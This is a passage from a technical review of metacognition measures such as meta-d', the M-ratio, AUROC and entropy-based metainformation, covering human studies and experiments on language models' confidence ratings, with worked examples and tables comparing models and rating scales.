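A finer rating scale needs more confidence criteria. A scale from 1 to 5 has eight, four for each answer. Usually no value of d' reproduces all the counts exactly, so the software searches for the meta-d' and confidence criteria that make the observed ratings most probable.

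The example also has no response bias, so c stays at 0 whatever d' we try. For a biased model, we have to decide what "the same bias" means when d' changes. Maniscalco and Lau (2014), in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, hold the relative criterion c ÷ d' constant. An observer with a d' of 3 and a c of 1 calls 69% of positive sentences positive. If d' fell to 1 and c stayed at 1, the criterion would lie beyond the centre of the positive curve, and the observer would call only 31% of them positive. Keeping c ÷ d' at one third moves the criterion to 0.33, which is still between the centres of the two curves.

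Maniscalco and Lau also simulated one way confidence can lose information. Their observer had a d' of 2 but based its ratings on a noisier copy of the evidence behind its answers. When the added noise had the same spread as the evidence, meta-d' was 1.07. However, other mechanisms could produce the same ratings, so a low meta-d' isn't enough to identify the cause.

### Ratios above 1 and constant ratings

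The M-ratio can also exceed 1. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that confidence draws on information beyond what was used to choose the answer. For example, a person may notice a mistake just after responding.

The invented model Q gives such a result if we assume that its 100 answers came from a two-choice task with no response bias. Its accuracy of 80% then implies a d' of 1.68. Q gave the higher rating to 70 of its 80 correct answers and 5 of its 20 errors. An ideal observer with the same d' that gave the higher rating to 70 correct answers would also give it to about 12 errors. An ideal observer would need a d' of about 3.1 to produce Q's ratings, so Q's M-ratio is about 1.8. Possible explanations include access to extra information and a mix of easy and hard questions.

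Meta-d' is undefined for P and R because they give every answer the same rating. An ideal observer with any d' would do the same if its confidence criteria were extreme enough, so the ratings fit every value of meta-d' equally well. AUROC handles this case better, since it gives both models 0.5. The problem matters for language models because their ratings often barely vary.

### Assumptions and the amount of data

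The fit assumes a choice between two alternatives and normally distributed evidence for each, with equal variance. It also assumes the confidence criteria stay fixed during the test. Fleming (2017), in *HMeta-d*, notes that this assumption may fail in people, who adjust their criteria from one trial to the next. Starting a new conversation for each question removes that problem for a language model.

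The two-choice requirement is the most restrictive. For tasks with more alternatives, Fleming suggests AUROC instead.

Ratings alone can't show whether the spreads are equal. Maniscalco and Lau found that an observer with unequal spreads can produce almost the same ratings as one with equal spreads whose confidence tracks accuracy better for one kind of answer than for the other. Maniscalco, in *Type 2 signal detection theory analysis using meta-d'*, therefore recommends assuming equal spread unless the experimenter has measured it by moving the type 1 criterion without ratings, for example by changing the payoffs.

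In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli found that token-probability confidence had unequal spreads for correct and wrong answers in all 42 combinations of model, question set and temperature. Meta-d' assumes equal spread for the two kinds of stimulus, not for correct and wrong answers, so the result is little evidence about a proper two-choice task. It is a reason for caution when applying meta-d' to open-ended questions by treating "correct" and "incorrect" as the two stimuli.

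The method also needs a lot of data, especially errors. Fleming simulated groups of 20 subjects with between 20 and 400 trials each. Below about 200 trials per subject, the standard fits too often indicated that a group's M-ratio differed from its true value. They tended to underestimate the ratio when d' was low and overestimate it when d' was high. Some combinations of answer and rating, such as an error with top confidence, may never occur, so the standard fits add a small number to every count, which can distort the result.

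Fleming's alternative is a hierarchical Bayesian fit, which starts from a prior distribution over plausible values and updates it with the counts. It treats each subject's M-ratio as a draw from a group distribution and estimates both together, so the estimate for a subject with few trials also uses the other subjects' data. The fit gives a range of credible values and needs no correction for empty counts. In the simulations, it controlled false positives down to about 50 trials per subject. Fleming applied it to seven patients with damage to the front of the brain and found lower metacognitive efficiency on a visual task than in 19 healthy people.

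The advantage is smaller for a single language model, because there is no group data to inform its estimate. Researchers could treat several models as a group, but the fit would then pull their ratios towards each other, which is a drawback if the purpose is to compare them.

### Three models on three two-choice tasks

Servajean and Servajean chose tasks that meet the two-choice requirement. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 decided whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether a "the" was missing from it. They gave a confidence rating from 1 to 5 with each answer. Each model judged 20,000 sentences for sentiment and 10,000 for each of the other tasks. Sentiment needed more because d' was above 3, and an unbiased observer at that level is wrong only about 5% of the time.

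| Task | Model | d' | Meta-d' | M-ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Sentiment | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Sentiment | Mistral | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Speech or writing | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Speech or writing | Mistral | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
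| Missing word | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Missing word | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Missing word | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

All nine M-ratios were clearly below 1, so every model's ratings lost some of the available information. GPT-5 and DeepSeek each had about the same ratio on all three tasks, but Mistral's was higher on sentiment than on the other two.

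AUROC closely followed task performance, with a rank correlation of 0.9 with d'. DeepSeek's M-ratio was about 0.7 on both sentiment and missing words, but its AUROC fell from 0.80 on sentiment to 0.57 on missing words. AUROC alone would suggest that DeepSeek monitored itself much worse on missing words. Judged by M-ratio, it used its evidence about equally well on both tasks but had much less evidence when looking for missing words.

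The low AUROCs probably reflect coarse confidence ratings as well as task performance. GPT-5 had a meta-d' of 2.00 on speech and writing. An ideal observer with a d' of 2.00 has an AUROC of about 0.80 on a fine rating scale, but GPT-5's was 0.73. The models used the full rating scale only for sentiment, and on the other tasks Mistral used essentially two of the five ratings. Coarse ratings lower AUROC, but the meta-d' fit allows for them by giving the ideal observer equally coarse ratings.

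Servajean and Servajean also picked out a comparison in which the two metrics give opposite rankings. DeepSeek on sentiment has a higher AUROC than Mistral on speech and writing (0.80 against 0.67) but a lower M-ratio (0.69 against 0.77), and both differences are statistically significant. Few people choosing a model would make this comparison, because it changes both the model and the task. Within each task, the two metrics ranked the models in the same order, except for GPT-5 and Mistral on sentiment, whose M-ratios did not differ significantly. The M-ratio therefore mattered most for comparing one model's self-monitoring across tasks.

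GPT-5 ran with medium reasoning effort and DeepSeek with its thinking mode off, so the gap between them may reflect those settings. Wrong labels could also lower the ratios. If annotators mislabelled a sentence's sentiment, a model that answered correctly with high confidence would be scored as confidently wrong. With so few real errors, even a few such cases could noticeably lower the ratios.

A further experiment partly tests the theory behind the M-ratio. Servajean and Servajean warned the models in the prompt that one of the two answers carried a high risk, and in most cases the models became less likely to give that answer. In signal detection theory, such a warning should move the criterion and leave d' unchanged. The models fit this prediction fairly well, though not exactly. Of 27 comparisons of d' between prompts, only four showed a clear change, although one of those was a 41% difference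 for GPT-5 on missing words.

### Do some confidence scales work better?

Dai and Wang found that ratings on the usual scale from 0 to 100 cluster on a few round numbers, then used meta-d' to compare that scale with others. They kept the questions the same and changed the top of the scale to 5, 10, 20 or 50. In other tests they raised the bottom or used unusual ranges such as 3 to 38. The table shows the average M-ratio they reported for seven models.

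| Scale | Average M-ratio |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.70 |
| 0–10 | 0.77 |
| 0–20 | 0.82 |
| 0–50 | 0.77 |
| 0–100 | 0.76 |

The 0–20 scale did best for every model. For the two models that Dai and Wang tested at three temperatures, its advantage over the usual scale was the same at all three. A 60–100 scale lowered GPT-5.2's ratio from 0.92 to 0.69 and Qwen3-30B's from 0.62 to 0.43. The models crowded their ratings near the top of that range. On the 3–38 scale, 9% to 21% of ratings fell clearly outside the permitted range.

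These figures are not M-ratios in Maniscalco and Lau's sense. None of the three question sets is a two-choice task: one has four options per question, one is multiple choice, and one asks for free-form answers to mathematics problems. The definition of d' is a bigger problem. In Dai and Wang's formulas, d' and meta-d' are both

z(share of correct answers with confidence above a threshold) − z(share of wrong answers with confidence above it)

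and differ only in the threshold. If the thresholds were equal, every model would have a ratio of 1. The denominator contains no separate information about how well the model does the task, so dividing by it can't correct for task performance.

A difference of this kind is a type 2 d', which can shift with bias. Changing the scale also changes which ratings count as high. Dai and Wang converted all ratings to a range from 0 to 1 and used thresholds of 0.90 and 0.95. At the 0.90 threshold, the ratings that count as high are only 5 on the scale from 0 to 5, 19 and 20 on the scale from 0 to 20, and 91 to 100 on the usual scale. This may explain some of the differences between scales.

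The 0–20 scale may still be better. It also had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), but ECE measures calibration, not sensitivity. Each model's accuracy varied by less than one percentage point across the five scales, so this comparison hardly needed a correction for task performance, and AUROC would have been a simpler test. On the 0–100 scale, where Dai and Wang reported both, AUROC and their M-ratio ranked the six main models in the same order.

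### Efficiency and reliable warnings

A user who relies on confidence ratings to catch errors may not care how efficiently the model uses its evidence. Maniscalco and Lau distinguish absolute sensitivity, which meta-d' measures, from relative sensitivity, which compares meta-d' with d'. In their example, two observers both have a meta-d' of 1, but one has a d' of 1 and the other a d' of 2. The observers' ratings separate right answers from wrong ones equally well, but their M-ratios are 1 and 0.5.

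We can use the model in the worked example as the observer with the lower ratio. Suppose the other observer, like the model, gives high ratings to 45% of its correct answers and 22% of its errors.

| | M-ratio of 1 | M-ratio of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| d' | 1 | 2 |
| Accuracy | 69% | 84% |
| High ratings per 1,000 answers | 375 | 410 |
| Errors among them | 67 (18%) | 35 (9%) |

The observer with the lower M-ratio gives more high-confidence answers, and its error rate on them is half the other observer's. Almost any user would prefer it, so choosing a system by M-ratio alone would be a mistake.

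Meta-d' can also overstate how useful the ratings are to a user. The fit sets separate confidence criteria for each of the two possible answers, so meta-d' ignores any mismatch between them. Maniscalco and Lau give the example of an observer with a d' of 2 who gives high confidence to 59% of its correct answers and 14% of its errors. If the observer becomes stricter about one answer and more lenient about the other, the share of errors rated high can stay at 14% while the share of correct answers rated high falls to 54%. Meta-d' treats this as a change in bias, but for a user who applies one confidence threshold to all answers, the ratings now separate correct answers from errors less well. AUROC includes this loss, as well as the loss from coarse ratings.

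Meta-d' has been used at least once to choose between models. *Metacognitive Sensitivity for Test-Time Dynamic Model Selection* (Trinh, Pham and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that decides which of two classifiers to trust for each image. The system uses each classifier's confidence in the current image and the classifier's meta-d' over the last 100 images, and learns from its results. After 1,000 images, it was 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the better classifier in each pair. Using meta-d' rather than the M-ratio was sensible, because the choice depends on how informative each classifier's confidence is, whatever the reason. But the images belonged to ten classes, and meta-d' assumes only two choices. The paper also compared the system only with the individual classifiers, so the confidence values alone might have produced the same gain.

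Efficiency is more useful to someone who wants to improve a model. GPT-5 and DeepSeek had the same d' on sentiment, but DeepSeek's meta-d' was 0.52 lower. DeepSeek's warnings could improve if it used the evidence it already has better, even without answering more questions correctly. Fleming similarly recommends the M-ratio for comparing groups or conditions that differ in task performance, and a measure of sensitivity for testing whether any metacognition is present.

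The ratio can also show when better self-monitoring won't be enough. DeepSeek's d' for detecting missing words was only 1.26. Even with perfect efficiency, a fine rating scale and no response bias, its AUROC would be about 0.70, still below the 0.77 that GPT-5 achieved with imperfect ratings. A user who needs reliable warnings on that task would do better to choose a model that detects missing words more accurately.

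## Tests of the measures on human data

In theory, the M-ratio depends neither on how well someone does a task nor on how confident they tend to be. Rahnev tested whether this holds for people by comparing the M-ratio with 16 other measures on six datasets from the Confidence Database, a public collection of experiments. All six used two-choice perceptual tasks, such as judging whether a display held more X's or O's, and participants rated their confidence in each answer.

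Five of the measures do not correct for task performance: meta-d', AUROC, gamma, phi and the confidence gap, which is average confidence on right answers minus average confidence on wrong ones. Rahnev corrected each of them in two ways, using the value expected from an ideal observer with the same d' and criteria. The ratio version divides the observed value by the expected value, and the difference version subtracts the expected value from the observed one. For meta-d' the expected value is d', so the ratio version is the M-ratio. The last two measures, meta-noise and meta-uncertainty, come from explicit models of how confidence goes wrong.

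### Damaging the ratings on purpose

A valid measure should fall when confidence becomes less informative. Rahnev lowered confidence by one point on some right answers and raised it by one point on some wrong ones, changing 2%, 4% or 6% of the ratings. All 17 measures fell, with average meta-d' dropping from 1.14 to 0.98, 0.84 and 0.72 on one set of data.

The same happens with the invented model Q. If its confidence drops from 0.99 to 0.90 on three right answers and rises from 0.90 to 0.99 on one wrong answer, its AUROC falls from 0.81 to 0.77.

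Even the total Brier score would pass this test, because every change moves confidence further from correctness. The test is more useful for comparing the measures' precision. Rahnev divided each measure's fall by how much the measure normally varied between blocks of trials. With 2% of ratings damaged, the average fall was 0.35 standard deviations in blocks of 50 trials and 1.04 in blocks of 400, so this much damage is hard to distinguish from chance variation when there are few trials. Sixteen of the measures were about equally precise, but meta-uncertainty was only a little more than half as precise.

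### Ratios correct for performance better than differences

To test dependence on task performance, Rahnev compared easy and hard trials from the same people. In one experiment, 20 people judged the tilt of a striped patch at three levels of contrast. In the other two, more than 460 people each judged which of two boxes held more dots. The effect sizes below are Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. A positive value means the score rose when the task got easier.

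| Measure | Uncorrected | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-d' | 2.47 | −0.18 | −0.58 |
| AUROC | 2.29 | −0.39 | −0.49 |
| Gamma | 2.95 | −0.11 | −0.39 |
| Phi | 1.34 | −0.17 | −0.30 |
| Confidence gap | 1.81 | −0.23 | −0.55 |

The uncorrected measures depend very strongly on performance. Every corrected score fell when the task got easier, so both corrections overshoot, but the ratios overshoot less.

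Guggenmos illustrates the problem with using the difference meta-d' − d' by considering an observer who picks confidence ratings at random. The observer's meta-d' is about 0 however easy the task is, so the difference is about −d' and gets worse as the observer gets better at the task. The ratio meta-d'/d' (M-ratio) stays at about 0. Whenever meta-d' is a fixed fraction of d', the difference also falls as d' rises, but more slowly. In Servajean and Servajean's experiment, DeepSeek's M-ratio was about 0.7 on both sentiment and missing words, but the difference was −0.99 on sentiment and −0.37 on missing words. Someone using the difference would conclude that DeepSeek monitored itself much worse on sentiment, the task it did better. Liu and colleagues still list the difference beside the ratio as a measure of efficiency for language models.

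Guggenmos had tested the two corrections earlier on a broader sample from the same database, with 1,757 people who had completed at least 400 trials and had a d' above 0.5. An estimate of d' that is too high by chance also makes the ratio too low, so chance error alone can make the ratio appear to fall as d' rises. Guggenmos therefore computed d' from one half of each person's trials and efficiency from the other half. Both measures still fell as d' rose, with a slope of −0.17 for the difference and −0.08 for the M-ratio.

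These comparisons were between people, so those who did better at the task might really have been less efficient. That explanation doesn't fit Rahnev's data, in which the same people did both the easy and the hard trials. The small decline in the M-ratio is therefore probably due at least partly to the measure itself.

### Why AUROC moves with overall confidence

Rahnev used data from past participants, so he simulated a change in confidence bias by recoding their ratings. Xue, Shekhar and Rahnev developed the method in *Examining the robustness of the relationship between metacognitive efficiency and metacognitive bias* (2021). It turns a four-point scale into a three-point scale in two ways. In the lower-confidence version, ratings of 1, 2, 3 and 4 become 1, 1, 2 and 3. In the higher-confidence version, they become 1, 2, 3 and 3. The participants' answers don't change, so d' stays the same.

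AUROC doesn't change when ratings are only shifted or stretched, but it was higher in the higher-confidence version, with an effect size of 0.51, because recoding merges two ratings. Here is an invented example with 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones.

| Original rating | Right | Wrong | Lower-confidence version | Higher-confidence version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 30 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
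| 2 | 15 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 5 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

AUROC is 0.74 on the original ratings, 0.71 in the lower-confidence version and 0.73 in the higher-confidence version. Merging ratings 1 and 2 loses useful information because answers with those ratings differ widely in accuracy (38% and 75%), while merging ratings 3 and 4 loses little because their answers are almost equally accurate (88% and 91%).

Rahnev's result therefore doesn't contradict the theory, and the same effect occurs on any coarse scale. A person who becomes more confident gives a 4 to answers that used to get a 3, so the ratings lose some distinctions between answers and gain others.

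Meta-d' should correct for this, since the fit assumes an ideal observer with an equally coarse scale. In practice the M-ratio also rose with confidence, by 0.27 in Rahnev's data and by 0.14 to 0.31 in the three tasks that Xue and colleagues analysed. The ratio versions of AUROC and gamma rose less, by 0.09 and 0.001. Uncorrected gamma fell by 0.61.

One explanation is that people's high ratings are noisier than their low ones. In *The Nature of Metacognitive Inefficiency in Perceptual Decision Making*, Shekhar and Rahnev reduced ratings to "high" and "low" and moved the cut-off between them. An ideal observer's meta-d' would be the same at every cut-off, but people's meta-d', M-ratio, AUROC and phi all fell as the cut-off rose.

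Missing data can produce a similar fall. Suppose 20 people are each expected to make 0.5 confident errors in a test, and ten of them make one while ten make none. If the researchers drop the ten who made none because the fit fails, the remaining ten have twice the true rate of confident errors and appear less sensitive than they are. Shekhar and Rahnev repeated their analysis without the cut-offs at which this was likely, and their main results held. Dropping the subject areas in which a language model made no confident errors would make the model appear less sensitive in the same way.

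Bias towards one of the two answers had no clear effect on any of the 17 measures. That result comes from only ten people using a two-point confidence scale, so it is weak evidence.

### How many trials a reliable score needs

Rahnev measured reliability within a test by correlating scores from odd- and even-numbered trials. With 50 trials in each half, the average correlation across the measures was 0.42. It rose to 0.86 with 100 trials and 0.97 with 400.

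Reliability between days was much worse. For 70 people who did the same task on six days, the M-ratio's test-retest reliability was 0.16 with 50 trials a day and 0.42 with 400. The uncorrected measures were more reliable, and the confidence gap reached 0.75. But these measures all depend on d', which was also stable from day to day, at 0.84, so they may have been repeatable partly because they were measuring task performance.

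Guggenmos found lower reliability within a test. The correlation between M-ratios from the two halves of a test was 0.6 or lower with fewer than 400 trials, about 0.7 with 400 to 600, and about 0.85 with 600 to 800. (Guggenmos calls this test-retest reliability, but the data came from splitting a single test.) Rahnev attributes the lower figures to the many studies in Guggenmos's sample that mixed conditions. Their recommendations are still similar. Guggenmos suggests a minimum of 400 trials, and Rahnev suggests 100 for comparing conditions within a person and 400 for comparing people.

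Observers' accuracy affects reliability as much as the number of trials does. In Guggenmos's simulations of tests with 400 to 600 trials, the M-ratio's reliability was about 0.4 when observers got 60% right and about 0.8 when they got 80% right. At 60% accuracy, even 1,000 trials gave a reliability of only 0.6.

Dividing by d' is a large part of the problem. Suppose meta-d' is two thirds of d', but the estimate of d' can be off by up to 0.1. If d' is 2, the M-ratio will be between 0.63 and 0.70. If d' is 0.3, it can be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.0. Rahnev recommends using tasks with a d' above 1, which is about 69% accuracy. For harder tasks, Rahnev suggests looking at both an uncorrected measure and a difference measure, because their errors go in opposite directions.

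Of the 1,757 people in Guggenmos's data, 2.4% had a negative M-ratio and 4% had one above 1.5. Guggenmos recommends raising M-ratios below 0 to 0 and lowering those above 1.6 to 1.6 when there are fewer than 600 trials. This made scores more repeatable, but it would hide a real ratio above 1.6, such as the 1.8 that Q gets when its answers are treated as two-choice.

### Meta-noise and meta-uncertainty

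The M-ratio compares ratings with those of an ideal observer, but it does not model what makes real ratings worse. Meta-noise and meta-uncertainty each measure one specific fault.

Shekhar and Rahnev introduced meta-noise to explain why high confidence ratings seemed less reliable. In their model, the criterion for the answer is fixed, but the confidence criteria vary from trial to trial. The confidence criteria follow a lognormal distribution, so they never cross the answer criterion, and those farther from it vary more. Meta-noise is the size of this variation. Shekhar (2023) compared 14 models of confidence on three experiments, and this model fitted best on two.

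Meta-uncertainty comes from Boundy-Singer, Ziemba and Goris (2022), in *Confidence reflects a noisy decision reliability estimate*. Their model bases confidence on

(evidence − criterion) ÷ estimated noise

where the estimated noise is the observer's own guess at how unreliable the evidence is. An observer who guesses too low on some trial will be too confident on that trial. Meta-uncertainty is how much the guess varies.

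| Measure | Effect of an easier task | Effect of higher confidence |
|---|---|---|
| M-ratio | −0.18 | 0.27 |
| Meta-noise | −0.29 | −0.21 |
| Meta-uncertainty | 0.06 | 0.27 |

Neither model's measure is clearly better than the M-ratio, but both are useful as a check on it. Higher confidence pushes meta-noise and the M-ratio in opposite directions, so if both indicate better metacognition in the same condition, a shift in overall confidence is unlikely to be the cause. Both models can also fit several levels of difficulty at once, whereas pooling those levels inflates the M-ratio.

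The measured dependence of meta-uncertainty on performance may be tiny partly because the measure is imprecise, and noise shrinks effect sizes. The two measures also hardly correlated with each other across people (0.03 to 0.15), so they can't both be good measures of a single ability. Neither can fall below zero, so neither can represent confidence that draws on information not used in the answer.

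### A good default that needs careful reading

Rahnev concludes that no measure is perfect and that the M-ratio remains a good default. Meta-noise and the ratio versions of gamma and phi did about as well, but researchers know the M-ratio better. Rahnev advises using several measures and avoids using the difference versions to correct for performance.

According to the study, an M-ratio below 1 does not always mean that information was lost between the answer and the confidence rating, although it is commonly read that way. The ratio also falls when people's confidence criteria vary from trial to trial, even if all the evidence reaches the confidence rating. The way people decide can lower it too. *Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition* reports that the M-ratio changed when experimenters asked people to favour speed or accuracy.

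Opposite effects on confidence can also cancel each other out. In *The confidence-noise confidence-boost (CNCB) model of confidence rating data*, Mamassian and de Gardelle (2025) separate noise added to confidence from a "boost", which is information that confidence uses but the answer didn't. With only two confidence levels, an observer with a noise of 0.5 and a small boost of 0.2 can produce exactly the same type 2 hit and false-alarm rates as one with a noise of 1.39 and the maximum boost of 1. A scale with more levels helps to distinguish the two observers.

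This limits what we can infer from the nine ratios below 1 in Servajean and Servajean's experiment. The models may have lacked access to their own evidence, or they may have had it but used the rating scale inconsistently, and the ratio doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

### Which results apply to language models

A difference from d' overcorrects, a ratio to d' becomes unstable when d' is small, and merging ratings changes AUROC. These effects come from the arithmetic, so they apply to any set of answers and ratings, whether from people or language models.

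The advice on trial numbers needs to be converted into numbers of errors. A person who does 400 trials at 80% accuracy makes 80 errors. A language model with 95% accuracy would have to answer 1,600 questions to make as many. It is at least easy to give a model more questions, if enough suitable ones exist.

Rahnev also excluded participants whose accuracy was below 60% or above 95%, or who gave the same confidence rating on more than 85% of trials, because their metacognitive scores can be unstable. Many language models would be excluded for repeating the same rating, so the study provides little evidence about how the measures behave on such ratings.

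The effect sizes themselves shouldn't be carried over to language models, because they depend on how much people differ from one another and come only from perceptual tasks. The test-retest values may partly reflect real changes in people from one day to the next, which a model with fixed weights doesn't undergo. A model's results are more likely to be inconsistent because of changes in the prompt or the rating format.

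The biggest limitation is that none of the ten corrected measures applies to open-ended questions, because each needs an expected value computed from d'. AUROC, gamma, phi and the confidence gap still work on such questions, but in Rahnev's tests they were among the measures that depended most on task performance.

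## Information measures for open-ended answers

We need d' to compute an M-ratio, but we can't calculate d' for open-ended questions because they don't have two kinds of stimulus to tell apart. Some researchers therefore use measures from information theory, which require only confidence and correctness.

### Why the M-ratio stays near 1

One workaround treats "correct" and "incorrect" as the two stimuli and uses confidence as both the response and the rating. Confidence above a middle cut-off counts as the response "correct", and its distance from the cut-off counts as the rating. The cut-off gives d', and the finer ratings on either side give meta-d'.

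Cacioli objects that meta-d' and d' come from the same table of correctness by confidence. Suppose confidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for correct answers and one for wrong answers. The distance between the curves is the same wherever we measure it, so meta-d' equals d' and the M-ratio is 1. The M-ratio is therefore the same for a weak confidence signal, with curves 0.5 standard deviations apart and an AUROC of 0.64, as for a strong one, with curves 2 standard deviations apart and an AUROC of 0.92.

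An M-ratio computed this way moves away from 1 when one curve is wider than the other. In Cacioli's data, these M-ratios had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the ratio of the two curves' spreads, and Cacioli replaced them with an information measure.

Servajean and Servajean are less strict and accept relabelling if researchers are cautious about its assumptions. A relabelled meta-d' may be usable by itself because it still describes how far apart confidence is for correct and wrong answers. Dividing it by d' fails because this cancels the difference we wanted to measure.

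### Questions with four options

Multiple-choice questions have a fixed list of answers, but four options don't match the two stimuli that d' assumes. Researchers could cut each question down to one right and one wrong option, which would give a proper d'. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) used a two-option version of the misconceptions test TruthfulQA in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, though they measured sensitivity in other ways. Choosing between two options is easier, so the result may not hold for the original questions.

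A metric can also use the model's probability for every option. In *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition*, Meyen, Göppert and colleagues (2025) worked out how informative such probabilities can be about the right option. With four equally likely options and an accuracy of 40%, the most informative model gives one or two options zero probability and the rest equal probability. The least informative model always gives 40% to its answer and 20% to each of the others. Token probabilities can show which options the model has ruled out, which a single confidence rating can't.

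Multiple choice also allows lucky guesses. Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions without guessing, and its confidence is high on only those 60. If the questions are open-ended and it gets the other 40 wrong, its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. With four options, it will guess about 10 of the 40 correctly, and its confidence won't distinguish those from the wrong guesses. Its AUROC falls from 1 to 0.93, even though its confidence still identifies the questions it can answer without guessing.

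### Uncertainty in bits

The measure that Dayan introduced, metacognitive information, is the amount by which confidence reduces uncertainty about whether an answer is correct. Information theorists measure uncertainty as entropy, in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. If a share p of the answers is correct, the entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This is 1 bit when half the answers are right and 0 when all or none are.

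Q is right 80% of the time, so its correctness has an entropy of 0.722 bits. Its 75 answers at 0.99 are 93% correct, which leaves 0.353 bits of uncertainty about each of them. Its 25 answers at 0.90 are 40% correct, which leaves 0.971 bits. The average that remains is

0.75 × 0.353 + 0.25 × 0.971 = 0.508 bits

Q's confidence therefore removes 0.722 − 0.508 = 0.214 bits. Dividing this by the original 0.722 gives the normalised metacognitive information, which is 0.30. P and R have only one confidence level each, so their confidence removes nothing and both score 0.

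The calculation closely resembles dividing the Brier score's resolution by its uncertainty, which gives 0.33 for Q. Both give the share of the uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes, but the Brier ratio measures that uncertainty by variance instead of entropy.

Scores on this scale tend to look low. One person in Dayan's data judged the tilt of striped patches and was right on 855 of 998 trials. With the ratings split into high and low, 99% of the high-confidence answers were right, compared with 76% of the low-confidence ones. Knowing the rating removes 0.094 of the 0.593 bits of uncertainty about whether an answer was right, which gives a score of only 0.16.

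### Choosing what to divide by

Dayan's other version, which divides by the information that an ideal observer with the same d' would provide, can't be used on open-ended questions. Meyen and colleagues added relative metainformation, which divides by the most information that confidence could provide at the observed accuracy.

They illustrated the measures with 400 invented answers to a two-choice task. The answers were 70% correct, and confidence removed 0.14 bits.

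| Divided by | Bits | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Information from an ideal observer with the same d' | 0.056 | 2.5 |
| Most that confidence could provide at 70% accuracy | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| All the uncertainty about correctness | 0.88 | 0.16 |

The same ratings look better than ideal, middling or poor, depending on the denominator.

Meyen and colleagues call dividing by entropy "overly penalizing" in two-choice tasks. An observer who gave an answer less than a 50% chance would switch to the other one, so every answer is at least 50% likely to be right. At 70% accuracy, even the best confidence ratings can then remove only 0.28 of the 0.88 bits of uncertainty about whether an answer is right. Open-ended questions don't have this 50% minimum. A model may correctly assign only a 5% chance to its best guess at a novel's author. Its confidence could in principle remove nearly all the uncertainty, so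 entropy is a reasonable denominator for open-ended questions.

It also suits cases where confidence ratings are based on better information than the answers were. Dayan simulated an observer who chose with a d' of 1 and then received much stronger evidence before giving a rating. The ratings provided 12 times as much information as an ideal observer's and removed 70% of the uncertainty. The percentage is clearer, because the ratio is hard to interpret. A model that looks up its answer before rating it might produce a similar result.

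### Scale, accuracy and evidence

The score stays at 0.30 if we replace Q's 0.99 and 0.90 with any two different numbers, or if we swap them so that the mostly wrong answers get the higher confidence. As Dayan notes, the measure does not depend on the labels on the confidence levels. Anyone who reports it should also check whether higher confidence goes with more accurate answers, for instance with AUROC.

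Dividing by entropy ensures that perfect confidence scores 1 at any accuracy below 100%, but it doesn't fully remove the effect of accuracy when confidence is imperfect. If we remove four of every five errors at each of Q's levels, the information falls from 0.214 to 0.065 bits and the normalised score from 0.30 to 0.24, while AUROC stays at 0.8125. AUROC doesn't depend directly on accuracy, so it doesn't need a correction for the base rate of correct answers, although Cacioli treats its lack of one as an advantage for the information measure.

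The measure corrects for the base rate, but not for the strength of the evidence or the mix of easy and hard questions. On a fine confidence scale, the ideal observer scores about 0.06 when its d' is 1 and 0.19 when its d' is 2, although it uses its evidence perfectly in both cases. A higher score after training could therefore mean better self-monitoring or just better evidence. Cacioli calls this a measure of metacognitive efficiency, but in Fleming and Lau's terms it is closer to a measure of sensitivity.

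### Chance information and the choice of bins

As with resolution, chance differences between bins raise the score. If we randomly split 100 answers from a model with 80% accuracy into ten equal bins, the bins appear to remove about 0.075 bits of uncertainty on average, over a third of what Q's confidence removes. With two bins, the average is about 0.007 bits.

The usual remedy is to shuffle the confidence values among the answers many times, recompute the information each time, and subtract the average. Cacioli used 2,000 shuffles for each estimate. For Q, the correction lowers the score only slightly, from 0.30 to 0.29. The method can also overcorrect. If a model's confidence perfectly separated its 80 right answers from its 20 wrong ones, subtracting the shuffled average with the same ten bins would lower its score from 1 to 0.90.

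Dayan regards sensitivity to the number of levels as an advantage, because a person who can distinguish an 82% chance from an 87% chance knows more than one who can't. In Dayan's data, information rose on average as the number of levels increased, up to ten. But Dayan had chosen the cut-offs to maximise the information, which by itself favours more levels. Dayan suggests choosing the cut-offs on separate data in future.

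A model can also state more distinct confidence values without getting better at separating its correct answers from its incorrect ones. Steyvers and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini to state confidence based on how often its sampled answers agreed. When they added a little random noise to the training targets, the model used 81 different values on trivia questions instead of 12. Its average AUROC across the tests was 0.76 with the noise and 0.77 without. If we gave each value its own bin on a test of 559 questions, chance alone would add roughly 0.1 bits to the information estimate with 81 values and 0.01 with 12.

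Equal-width bins also bring back the score's dependence on the confidence scale. If Q had stated 0.88 and 0.81, ten such bins would put all its answers in the same bin, and its score would be 0. Cacioli instead sets the bin edges at fixed percentiles of the confidence values, so the grouping depends only on their order. This works well for token probabilities, but verbalised confidence has too many ties to divide into equal groups. For verbalised confidence, it may be better to give each common value its own bin and merge the rare ones.

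### Validation on face matching

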